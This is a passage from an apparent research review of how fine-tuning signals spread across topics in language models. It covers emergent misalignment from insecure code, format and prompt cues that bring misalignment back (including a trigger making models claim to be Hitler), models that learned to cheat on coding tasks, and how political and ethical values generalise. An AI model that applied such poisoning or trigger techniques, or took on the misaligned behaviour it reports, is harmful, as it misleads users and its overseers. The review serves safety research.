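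The loss calculation gives a reason for the difference. In a mixture, the code examples keep rewarding the model for behaving badly in coding contexts. In sequential training, the second stage stops rewarding this behavior, but its chat examples don't directly correct it either. How much of the behavior remains depends on how far the corrections spread from chat to code. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in GPT-4o with a different benign dataset, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 benign examples.

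*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in answer length explained most of why a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers removed this difference but kept the meaning of the answers, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Insecure code and chat also differ in length and format, and a model could use these differences to tell them apart.

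The problem also occurs outside small experiments. In a 2025 study described by Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave safety training to models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The training removed misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models had to carry out tasks.

### What can act as a cue

The "topic" in a topic split can be any feature of the prompt that predicts which side the training answer takes, including its format or tone. Training data from different teams and suppliers often differ in such ways. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a 2026 study by Murray and colleagues found that models learn accidental links between a data batch's format and its content.

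One of their experiments shows how few examples this takes. The dataset had 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers, such as a favourite composer, matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Those 90 questions made up only 3% of the data, and all of them asked for the answer in an unusual format. The trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked to use this format, and behaved normally otherwise.

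Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training so that the unwanted behaviour looks requested by the user. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this largely or completely stopped the models from claiming to be Hitler when the system prompt was empty. When the instruction was put back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Several other system prompts also brought the behaviour back at substantial rates, including the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied greatly between runs. With one instruction to be funny while roleplaying, some models made the claim in 0% of answers and others in 90%.

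Inoculation had a similar effect with insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" later gave misaligned answers even when the system prompt described a direct and honest assistant. The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another dataset, users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. GPT-4.1 trained on these examples seemed normal in ordinary tests, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions used similar classroom wording. For GPT-4o trained on the same data, the rate was only 0.3%, so the two models didn't learn the cue equally strongly.

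The cues were weaker when a model trained on wrong answers it had written itself, or on answers written after reasoning. When GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong trivia answers from its own examples, 11.6% of its answers to the eight test questions were misaligned under the training prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the examples. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the figure was 18.4% after training on answers that the other model had written without reasoning. It fell to 6.3% when that model had reasoned first but the researchers removed its reasoning from the examples, and to 3.1% when they left the reasoning in. The reasoning often gave an innocent explanation for the wrong answer, which may have made DeepSeek-V3.1 less likely to learn a generally bad character.

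A model trained on thrift and animal welfare might therefore choose between them using a feature that the developer introduced into the data by accident. If the shopping examples contain prices in bold and the food examples are chatty, the model could base its answer to a chatty question about kettles on animal welfare. A test that varies only the subject would miss this.

### Why the general solution comes first

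When a dataset contains only one signal, both a narrow and a general solution fit it, and the loss calculation doesn't predict which one training will find. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this question directly in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that a model reaches general misalignment much more easily than narrow misalignment, as measured by efficiency and stability. Dubiński and colleagues add that the two correspond to distinct directions in the model's activations and that fine-tuning finds the general one by default.

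Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by changing only how the step size varied during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the step size to push the model out of one solution and into another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss gave better-aligned answers to unrelated questions. A large gap in alignment within such a pair would suggest that one run had found a narrower solution. The gaps were small, and they shrank as the researchers tested more questions. In most cases, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. The study covered only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that adjusting the training procedure is a weak substitute for adding data that penalise the general solution.

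Other research seems to point the opposite way, finding that language models often fail to connect what they learn in different contexts. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, call this compartmentalization and measured its harm in an artificial worst case. They divided ordinary web text evenly between up to eight "compartments" and gave each its own copy of the vocabulary. At the start of training, "apple" in one compartment was therefore as unrelated to "apple" in another as any two different words are.

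The trained models largely failed to learn that the compartments all follow the same rules of English. With eight compartments, a model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps to reach a given loss. Across six sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters, the final loss rose with the number of compartments, which suggests that the models used up their limited capacity by storing the same knowledge several times. Adding examples that translated text from one compartment to another usually didn't help, even though the models learned to translate almost perfectly.

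A model can also run out of capacity for one kind of data before another. In a second experiment, Howe and Wingate trained small models on facts about 15,000 invented people. When the facts appeared only in biographies, the models completed 83.8% of them correctly in that format. When the training data also contained the same facts as questions and answers, which didn't contradict the biographies, the biography score fell to 18.8%, while accuracy on the questions was close to 100%. Giving the formats separate vocabularies raised the biography score to 51.5%, so keeping them apart was better than letting them compete for the same weights.

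These results are compatible with the finding that general misalignment is the easier solution. Howe and Wingate trained their models from scratch, so nothing connected the compartments at the start. When they gave matching words identical starting representations instead, the penalty disappeared, although training could have separated the words again. A pretrained assistant already uses many of the same internal features to answer questions about shopping, food and rats. Fine-tuning that changes those features will affect all three topics, but two contexts with little in common may stay separate even without opposing data.

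A topic split also requires more data. If a model learns each topic separately, a topic that makes up 10% of the dataset could need up to ten times as much training as if the whole dataset taught the same lesson. A large assistant learning two simple preferences is unlikely to run short of capacity, so the added demand probably won't prevent a split. Howe and Wingate worked with small models and repeated presentations of the same content, so their figures don't predict the resources needed to hold two values.

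### From harmful data to legitimate values

Legitimate opinions also spread from one topic to another. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) reported that GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, trained on politically slanted answers about one topic, adopted the same slant on unrelated topics. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

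They also looked for its cause inside the models. For each of six topics, such as crime and immigration, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of a model and recorded which neurons differed most in activity between the two. About 4.35% of all neurons differed on all six topics, and about 0.65% were specific to individual topics. They then copied the activity of each group of neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model while it was generating text. Copying the general neurons' activity moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying the topic-specific neurons' activity mainly affected their own topic. This resembles the three-weight model, which has one component that acts everywhere and others that act locally.

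When Zhang, Yang and colleagues kept the general neurons fixed during training, the model still learned the trained topic, but its stance on other topics shifted less. They report an average reduction of 20.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. This seems to be an absolute difference, because their measure of spread fell from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, or about a third. Most of the spread remained, so other parts of the network must also carry a political stance from one topic to another.

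These experiments used one-sided training data. The loss calculation predicts that training on left-leaning answers about crime and right-leaning answers about the economy would make the pushes on the general neurons partly cancel, so the model would rely more on topic-specific neurons. Zhang, Yang and colleagues didn't test such a mixture, though their dataset would suit it because it contains a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to every question.

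Legitimate values will probably also behave differently from harmful and benign data. Safety training gives an assistant a strong habit of refusing harm, but probably no comparable habit of preferring animal welfare to low prices, or the reverse. In an even mixture of two fully opposed signals, the three-weight model becomes one-sided on each home topic, but its answers to neutral prompts depend on where it started. If it initially favoured welfare in 50% of those answers, it stays at 50%. If it started at 90%, it settles at about 68%, because it initially gives the thrift examples a lower probability, so they change its weights more. Such a model would choose kettles by price and dinners by welfare, and would switch between the two values from answer to answer about the town's rats.

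Two values may also fail to oppose each other in the data. The examples about kettles and phone contracts recommend the cheapest option but don't involve animals, so they don't penalise a model for caring about animals in general. The food examples often recommend a more expensive dish, which penalises a general preference for low prices. Training would then mainly confine thrift to its own topic, while animal welfare could spread to the rat question without raising the loss on any shopping example. Adding shopping questions in which the cheapest option harms animals, such as a coat filled with down from live-plucked geese, would remove this advantage.

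The recipe experiment had no such imbalance, because every safe recipe contradicted the rule "always add poison" and every poisoned recipe contradicted "never add poison". The conclusion most likely to carry over to legitimate values is that a model will use the topic to choose between two signals when the topic reliably predicts the answer. It is much less certain which signal will prevail on neutral prompts, because in all these experiments the original model's habits already favoured the benign side.

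## What decides which signal spreads to other topics?

The experiments with recipes and code don't show which of two values a model will apply to a neutral prompt, such as the question about the town's rats. This may depend on each signal's share of the data, how regular the signal is, how far the topic where it appears in training is from the prompt, and which other values tend to change with it. Researchers have varied share and regularity while keeping most other things fixed. Distance and links between values are harder to isolate because datasets about different topics or values usually also differ in wording, length and tone.

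### Share of the data

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports the most direct test of how a signal's share of the training data affects its spread. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers, varying the proportion of correct and bad answers. In one series the bad answers were health advice with subtle errors, and in another they were code with security flaws. The researchers then asked 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

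With health advice, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong. With code, it took 75%, and even then the misalignment was mild. So there is no single fraction at which a signal begins to spread. The test may explain part of the gap. About a quarter of its 44 questions were about health, the topic of the bad advice, and the grader didn't count code replies from models trained on code as misaligned.

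Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. Even when the mixture was 90% code, the models showed almost no misalignment without a coding cue, probably because they could confine the bad behaviour to code. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers on the same topic, so the model couldn't use the topic to determine which kind to give, and the bad examples kept strengthening any general tendency that made bad answers more likely. The two groups used different questions and graders, so their results are only loosely comparable.

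Wang and colleagues also looked for such a tendency inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. One of the features whose activity rose most after training on bad answers responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed them. These interventions are evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour.

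The feature's activity rose substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%. This would fit with bad data gradually raising the log-odds of a misaligned answer. Suppose the log-odds start at −10, or about one misaligned answer in 22,000. A rise of 4 multiplies the odds by 55, but the model still gives a misaligned answer only about once in 400 attempts. Another rise of 4 brings the rate to 12%. On this account, there appears to be a threshold because misaligned answers were so rare to begin with, and a mixture just below it has already changed the model.

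Two ordinary values would probably show no such threshold. If a model starts at 50% on a question about poison and traps, adding 1 to the log-odds of one answer raises its probability to 73%. A small share of one-sided data could therefore visibly change the model's answers to neutral prompts straight away.

The timing of the examples also matters more than their share of the data. Wang and colleagues made a model misaligned by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous case. (That makes 140 examples, but they report 120 in the text and 200 in a summary table.) But in the mixtures, some misalignment remained when secure code made up 1,500 of the 6,000 examples, or a quarter.

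Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of updates. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Benign data on another topic therefore stopped the harmful signal from spreading but did less to change behaviour on the topic it came from. Wang and colleagues measured other kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, and some had not fully returned to normal after 180 updates. Dubiński and colleagues found that a coding cue can bring back misalignment after benign training, which is another reason not to treat the recovery as complete.

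The starting model may matter too, depending on the training method. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiments on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which answers harmful requests but isn't generally malicious. After SFT on bad advice, it became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version. When they used reinforcement learning (RL) on another model, o3-mini, the version without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. This fits how RL works, since it trains a model on its own answers. The SFT result also suggests that safety training alone doesn't explain why models trained on SFT mixtures followed the benign data on ordinary questions, although these runs had no opposing signal.

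### How regular the signal is

Two signals with equal shares of the data may still differ in influence if only one follows a rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 math problems, each appearing twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

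To measure the outcome, Krestnikov divided the probability of the correct solution by the combined probability of that solution and every wrong one that could have appeared:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that only copies the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors. It scored 48.8% against the false rule, or 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length, so the correct solutions had no advantage over the false ones.

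A model can learn a false rule once and apply it to every problem, just as it can with the true rule. It can't predict a random error from the problem, so it has to memorise each error or spread its probability over many possible errors. The type of error also affected the answers the models generated. When they always picked the most probable token, the 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule.

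When both the correct and false solutions followed a rule, frequency mattered most. With false solutions in 60% of the data, the model favoured the false one for 72% of problems, and with 80% it did so for 90%. Random errors had much less influence. When each problem came with one correct solution and four different random errors, the model gave the correct solution 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

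Krestnikov originally suspected that models favour whichever answers are easier to compress, that is, those with a shorter description. He has since withdrawn this explanation. In one test, he made the false rule longer by increasing its table of constants from 1 to 64. This should have weakened the false rule and raised the correct solution's share, but the share was 55.6% with one constant and 51.3% with 64.

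The share did change when the model could predict which error would appear. In another experiment, each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and Krestnikov varied how he chose among them for the training data. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 54.9% when the choice was random and 43.4% when a single visible digit in the problem determined it. He found the same pattern in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

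The models may simply have become less sure of the correct answer without adopting the false system. The correct solution still had 65.1% of the combined probability of itself and the wrong answer that the digit selected. The table with one constant is an exception to the general pattern, because the correct solution kept an advantage over it even though it is a perfectly regular false rule. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

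His warning about scoring applies to experiments on values. Researchers often compare a correct answer with one wrong answer and record which has the higher probability under the model. Suppose a model gives the cheapest eggs a probability of 50% and gives 10% to each of five welfare-minded answers, such as free-range eggs, organic eggs or tofu. Thrift then scores higher in every comparison, even though the two values have equal total probability.

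This error was large in Krestnikov's data. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's advantage over random errors was 9.0 percentage points on his measure, 27.6 points when he compared it with only the one error in the training data, and 37.4 points when he counted how often it won such comparisons. In a related experiment, raising the number of false rules from one to two increased the win rate from 47% to 79%, while the correct solution's actual share stayed at about 48%. Researchers studying values can avoid this mistake by adding up the probabilities of all the answers on each side, or by sampling many answers and classifying them by side.

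These experiments measured competition between answers to the same kind of problem and did not test whether either rule spread to other topics. They also concern mathematical truth, in models far smaller than current assistants. They give no reason to expect one consistent value to prevail over another merely because people regard it as right. But if one group of annotators follows a clear principle and the other contradicts itself, the model may follow the clear principle more often than its share of the training data would suggest.

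### Distance between topics

Training on shopping should probably affect questions about household budgets more than questions about rats. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* tests how similarity between topics matters, using models fine-tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The models answered direct political questions and broader questions about worldview. The ideological shift became smaller as the questions became less similar in meaning to the training data. The fine-tuning still affected results on a task that measured gender bias, so its influence extended beyond stated opinions.

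They also trained models on documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis as facts. This changed the models' attitudes on closely related questions but not on loosely related ones, and didn't change their behaviour on other tasks. The form of a signal may therefore matter as well as its topic. An assistant that has read about the treatment of hens might describe cage eggs more critically without changing what it recommends for the rats, whereas one trained on welfare-minded conversations might change both. But the documents and the conversations also covered different subjects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of form.

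A signal can spread widely even when its values are only incidental to the content. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) examines left-leaning and right-leaning versions of professional material on subjects such as portfolio allocation, revenue forecasting and pricing strategy. Training on this material shifted models' views in other domains about 75% as much as training on openly ideological economics did. Human resources data with a focus on diversity produced a shift about 90% as large as left-wing economics data did, and the pattern across subjects was almost identical.

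These percentages compare one training set with another, not the shift on distant topics with the shift on the home topic, so the effect could still be weaker on more distant topics. The percentages do suggest that two quite different home topics can strengthen the same general left-right tendency. If thrift works the same way, thousands of examples about kettles and winter coats could also change the assistant's views on taxes or wages, although no one has tested that.

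*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) gave a less orderly result. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 98 examples in which the favourite team was from a coastal American state, and another copy on 99 examples in which it was a Southern team. Since people associate the regions with different politics, Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative. He asked both models to rate their support for nine political causes or positions on a scale from 0 to 9.

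Both models changed considerably, but in similar ways. They rated gun rights and abortion rights higher than the original model did. The original model rated support for ICE, the US immigration agency, at 5, while both fine-tuned models often rated it at 0. Both also occasionally rated gay marriage at 1, although the original model almost always rated it at 9. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain one of these ratings, it replied, "My response should have been a 9".

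Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, which the original model tended to deny having. They may also have become less coherent. Neither explanation depends on what the teams represent, and both predict similar changes in the two models. Training a third copy to name a favourite colour would have helped to test these explanations. Without that comparison, the study is evidence that narrow training can disturb answers on distant topics, but not that regional values spread to politics.

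### Links between values

A signal may also spread because the model associates the signal's value with other values. Training a model on justice might also make it favor fairness, and training on animal welfare might make it more concerned for the environment.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 15 values, one at a time. They used DPO on pairs of answers in which only the preferred answer expressed the chosen value. Then they had the models answer 6,360 prompts about political issues and used another language model to list the values in the answers. Models trained for justice often expressed fairness, those trained for creativity expressed innovation, and those trained for empathy expressed understanding.

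Most of these results come from models that were also instructed to express the value. In models that had already gone through SFT or further post-training, DPO alone raised the frequency of the target value only from about 3% to 4% on average. An instruction alone raised it to between 16% and 54%, depending on the model. The link between justice and fairness may therefore reflect how a model interprets the word "justice" more than what DPO taught it. The link could also be in the training data, because answers that mention justice often mention fairness too.

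The number of examples didn't predict how often a value appeared. Justice had 3,590 training pairs and appeared in about half of the answers, while curiosity had 15,758 pairs and appeared in 14%. This comparison doesn't show that quantity is unimportant, because Arora and colleagues didn't vary the number of pairs for a single value, and political questions offer more opportunities to mention justice than to show curiosity. They did vary β, the DPO constant that controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.01 raised the frequency of fairness from 39% to 82%, and of open-mindedness from 16% to 55%.

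Some side effects were hard to guess from the name of the value. Training for creativity reduced refusals of harmful requests more than training for violence or deception did. Training for any of the 15 values made the models use more empathetic and validating language. Because this happened with every value, it may come from something the datasets share, such as their style, rather than from links between the values.

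Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, study links among ten basic values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including security, power and tradition. They push a model towards or away from one value and record how its judgements change in thousands of scenarios. For each pair of values, they calculate the rank correlation between the changes, which shows whether the two tend to move together. Conformity, tradition and security often had the strongest links to the others, whichever value the researchers targeted.

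Chen and Shen found that two interventions could change the target by similar amounts but differ in how strongly other values moved together. But the links between values seem weak overall. Their overall score, as defined, can't be lower than 1, because every value correlates perfectly with itself, yet most of the scores they report are close to 0.12. If they left out these self-correlations, a score of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between two different values. Most of their experiments steered the model through examples in the prompt. They tried SFT and DPO on just one small model, Qwen3-4B, and didn't train on opposed values together.

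Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of training experiments, reported in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They took 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unnecessary refusals, from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They trained four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on one value at a time, using SFT for all 66 values and DPO for the 49 that had enough data. They then tested each trained model on scenarios in which two values supported different actions.

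Suppose a model acts on some other value in a proportion a of the relevant scenarios before training and a′ after. Liu and colleagues measure the spread to that value as (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the proportion rose and (a′ − a)/a if it fell. A model that moves from 60% to 80% has closed half of the gap to 100%, so it scores 0.5. A model that falls from 60% to 30% scores −0.5.

In Qwen-3-8B with DPO, the average score on the trained value was 0.33. The effect on other values, in either direction, averaged 0.18, more than half as large. In the worst case, training on one value gave a score of −0.79 on another, removing 79% of the model's adherence to that value. This kind of training therefore normally affects other values too, and it can weaken a value that nobody meant to change.

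### What can be predicted before training?

Liu and colleagues tested whether they could predict these effects without training a model on each value. They first used a program to measure how similar the values' written descriptions were in meaning. This similarity barely predicted actual spread (the rank correlation was 0.05), so a developer who reads a list of values and guesses which ones belong together may do little better than chance.

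The model's activations predicted the spread better. For each value, Liu and colleagues had the base model write answers that supported the value and answers that opposed it. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gives a direction called a persona vector. If the vectors for two values point in similar directions, training on one should raise the other. For the best methods, including persona vectors, the correlation between similarity and actual spread was about 0.45. No similarity measure can reach a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact differently than training on tact affects honesty. Liu and colleagues put the maximum at 0.89.

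A correlation of 0.45, calculated across many values, is useful for choosing which combinations to test first but too low to predict the result of a single combination. Liu and colleagues didn't alter a model's persona vectors to see whether the spread would change, so the vectors may only reflect whatever causes the spread.

Training a smaller model first seems much more accurate, though it takes more compute. After DPO, the pattern of spread in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 correlated at 0.93 with the pattern in the 32-billion-parameter version. Correlations between the Olmo and Qwen families were 0.87 to 0.94 when the training method was the same. Between SFT and DPO, they were only 0.58 to 0.69, even within a single model. Quirks of the datasets may explain part of both results, because the SFT and DPO runs used different data, while all the models trained with the same method used the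 same data. A developer should therefore run the small test with the actual training data and method.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on several values at once, the closest any of these studies comes to testing mixed values. They trained a separate copy of Qwen-3-8B on each of 64 sets of six values, using DPO with 2,000 pairs of answers per value. They chose the sets to vary widely in "coherence", the average similarity between the persona vectors of the six values.

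Then they tested how well each model kept to its values under pressure. They inserted a message in which the assistant seemed to have already acted against one of the values, followed by a user's request to "tell me more". Models trained on more coherent sets were more likely to return to their trained values, with a correlation of 0.43. Coherence calculated from written descriptions had a correlation of 0.12, which chance could easily explain.

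The researchers chose the sets for their coherence, but the sets also differed in which values they contained. Some values may be easier to maintain under pressure than others, regardless of the other values in the set. A stronger test would place the same value in several sets, some with similar values and some with dissimilar ones, and measure how well the model keeps to that value in each.

Liu and colleagues also tried to avoid contradictory signals by keeping only one pair of answers for each prompt, and they assigned each pair to a single value. They measured whether a model abandoned its values under pressure, but not which of two trained values it followed on neutral prompts or whether it switched between them. Low coherence might make switching more likely, since a model whose trained values have little in common may be easier to pressure into abandoning them, but this is a guess.

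For the assistant trained on thrift and animal welfare, a developer could train two small models, one on each signal, and ask both about the rats. If the thrift model recommends poison much more often than it did before training and the welfare model has hardly changed, thrift is more likely to determine how a model trained on both signals answers that question. But single-signal tests probably overstate the spread, because training on a mixture can confine each signal to its own topic, as in the three-weight model. How much two real signals confine each other depends on whether their examples conflict, which training on either signal alone can't show.

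A small run on the full mixture would avoid this problem. The developer could also build persona vectors for thrift and welfare and, during training, track the model's activations along them on neutral prompts. The toxic persona feature became more active well before GPT-4o gave any misaligned answers, so a similar measurement might show which value is spreading before the assistant's advice about rats changes.

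## Does it matter which signal comes last?

Developers usually train a model in stages, so they may train it on two opposed signals in separate datasets, one after the other. A developer might train on thrift in March and on animal welfare in April, or put documents about thrift into midtraining and welfare examples into SFT. The most recent signal often prevails, but in several experiments the effects of the earlier training largely persisted, and the content of the later data mattered more than its position in the sequence.

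### Why mixtures resist forgetting

When the gradients of the two losses, g_A for thrift and g_B for welfare, conflict, training on welfare alone raises the loss on thrift, and nothing in that stage opposes the rise. *Sim+Real* (2026), a study of models that predict physical systems, works out what happens when both datasets stay in training. If λ is the weight on thrift, each step follows λg_A + (1 − λ)g_B, and the loss on thrift changes by about

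−η(λ‖g_A‖² + (1 − λ) g_A·g_B).

The term with ‖g_A‖², the squared length of the thrift gradient, always lowers the loss on thrift. It usually grows as the model gets worse at the thrift examples, so training then pulls the model back towards thrift more strongly.

The three-weight model from the recipe example shows what this could mean for two values. It now has a general weight, one for shopping and one for food, which together give the log-odds that the model picks the cheapest option. All three weights start at zero, and each stage of training continues until the model takes the trained side 99% of the time on the home topic of that stage's signal. The table shows how often the model then picks the cheapest option.

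| Training | Kettles | Dinners | Cage eggs | Rats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift and welfare mixed | 99% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Thrift, then welfare | 76% | 1% | 9% | 24% |
| Welfare, then thrift | 99% | 24% | 91% | 76% |

In this model, the later signal dominates the responses to the neutral prompt and the egg question, which belongs to both topics. The earlier signal keeps most of its effect on its own topic, because the later examples never change that topic's weight. The exact figures depend on the three weights having equal influence. The model also wrongly predicts that later training on unrelated material would change nothing.

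### Order effects without opposed values

In experiments on other kinds of training, the later stage does not always erase the earlier one. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes runs in which researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, either by repeating a statement of each fact or through varied examples. The model then answered questions about the first fact correctly 8% to 9% of the time if they had taught the later facts by repetition, and 44% to 48% of the time if they had used varied examples. How they had taught the first fact made little difference. For some facts that the model could no longer give in answers, it still assigned the original statement a higher probability than before training, so testing answers alone can exaggerate forgetting.

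Preferences don't fade uniformly either. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) covers four settings in which DPO on one objective follows DPO on another. Depending on the setting, the earlier preference weakened, stayed the same or improved. In some cases, the changes affected different pairs of answers, and an average would have hidden them. The researchers found little evidence that directly opposed gradients were the main cause, and they point instead to how the objectives are related and how strong each signal is. The gradient formula is correct for a single small step but apparently predicts little about a whole stage of training.

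*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) combined two training objectives in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, either by alternating batches or by finishing one objective before starting the other, in each order. Neither order was reliably better, and alternating did no better than the stronger objective alone. However, both objectives were meant to make the model's behaviour more consistent, so they did not conflict as two values can.

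In reinforcement learning, training on domains together and training on them one after another both have drawbacks. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that when training moved from one domain to another, such as between mathematics and chat, gains in one stage could be offset by losses in another. Mixing the domains for the same number of steps also produced weaker models than training a specialist for each. The researchers recommend starting with the domains that leave a model's answers more varied. The same order is plausible for values, since RL can only reinforce a stance that the model still sometimes expresses.

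### Ships, crews and two motives

The ship-dispatch tests by Baines and colleagues are the most relevant experiments on values given in stages. The model acts as a dispatch clerk and has to assign a crew to each voyage. Each task lists one or more voyages and several crews, with each crew's skill, specialties, recent work and itemised price.

One motive, which the researchers call Charter, is to follow a set of rules that don't depend on price. A crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has done fewer than three runs that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. The job goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year, and three further rules break ties. The other motive, Coin, is to pick the crew with the lowest total price. Because price doesn't affect which crew the rules select, the researchers could make the two motives agree or disagree on any voyage by changing the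 prices.

The experiments started from pretrained models with up to 110 billion parameters. In midtraining, each model trained on synthetic documents about clerks who follow the Charter, synthetic documents about clerks who maximise profit or, as a control, only unrelated text. The synthetic documents included memos, incident reports and blog posts. Every model then went through the same ordinary instruction training and a final stage of SFT on 8,192 assignments. In the basic version, both motives favoured the same crew in every assignment. The test used voyages on which the motives favoured different crews.

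The table shows the results for the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, after 190 million tokens of midtraining. Each cell gives the share of Charter choices, then the share of cheapest choices. In the remaining cases, the model chose another crew or gave an answer that the researchers' program couldn't read.

| Midtraining | All 8,192 assignments fit both motives | 164 favour the cheapest crew | 164 favour the Charter crew |
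|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90%, 7% | 13%, 82% | 92%, 5% |
| Unrelated text | 37%, 55% | 5%, 92% | 77%, 9% |
| Coin | 5%, 92% | 0%, 62% | 38%, 46% |

Replacing 2% of the ambiguous assignments, which fit both motives, with opposed ones cut the Charter model's loyalty to its midtrained motive from 90% to 13% and the Coin model's from 92% to 46%. (The paper gives several token counts for the opposed data, so the number of examples is the safer measure.)

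Baines and colleagues describe both changes as reversals, but the Coin model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter crew. Comparison with the control models also shows that midtraining still had some influence. After the 164 cheapest-crew examples, the Charter model chose the Charter crew 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the control. In log-odds, the advantage that the Charter documents gave their model over the control fell from about 3 to about 1.1, while the Coin documents' advantage hardly shrank, from 2.5 to 2.3. The Coin and control models moved towards the Charter by similar amounts, but the Coin model started much further away.

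This resistance was unusual. In Gemma-3-27B, with the same amount of midtraining, the Charter model chose the Charter crew 75% of the time after ambiguous assignments but only 5% after the 164 opposed ones, while its control chose it 10% of the time. Baines and colleagues trained only one model for each combination in the table, so small differences between cells may be noise, but the large drop appeared in three models of different sizes.

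### Why 164 examples were enough

The opposed signal was stronger than the 2% figure suggests. When both motives favour the same crew, a model that follows the Charter and a model that minimises cost give the same correct answer and have the same loss. The other 8,028 assignments therefore did not push the model towards either motive. Every example that distinguished the motives favoured the same one, so the mixing fraction was 100% among the examples that could teach the model about the conflict.

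A model that fit such an SFT dataset perfectly would pick the cheapest crew whenever the motives disagree. The number of opposed examples determines only how close training gets to that behavior. Training made two passes through the data, for a total of 328 opposed examples, counting repeats. Increasing midtraining from 190 million to 1 billion tokens of Charter documents only raised the share of cases where GLM-4.5-Air chose the Charter crew from 13% to 17%.

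The closest test we found of two opposed signals in one dataset is the variation in which 10% of the final assignments (about 819 examples) supported one motive, another 10% supported the opposing motive, and the rest were ambiguous. Training on this mix removed most of the effect of midtraining in GLM-4.5-Air, whichever motive the midtraining documents had taught.

This fits the SFT optimum, which here gives each crew half the probability, whatever probabilities the model started with. But average shares across many voyages can't confirm that the model switches. A model that chose the Charter crew whenever it cost only slightly more, or whenever the request had a certain format, could produce the same average shares.

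Opposed examples can also have a large effect when the rest of the data contradict them. Anthropic proposed a form of midtraining in which a model is trained on documents about its "spec", a statement of how it should behave, before training on demonstrations that could fit several principles. Baines and colleagues repeated one of Anthropic's experiments with about 10,000 demonstrations that followed the spec, then replaced some of the answers with ones that contradicted it. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 6% with no contradictory answers to 31% when 2% of the answers were contradictory, and to 67% when 20% were.

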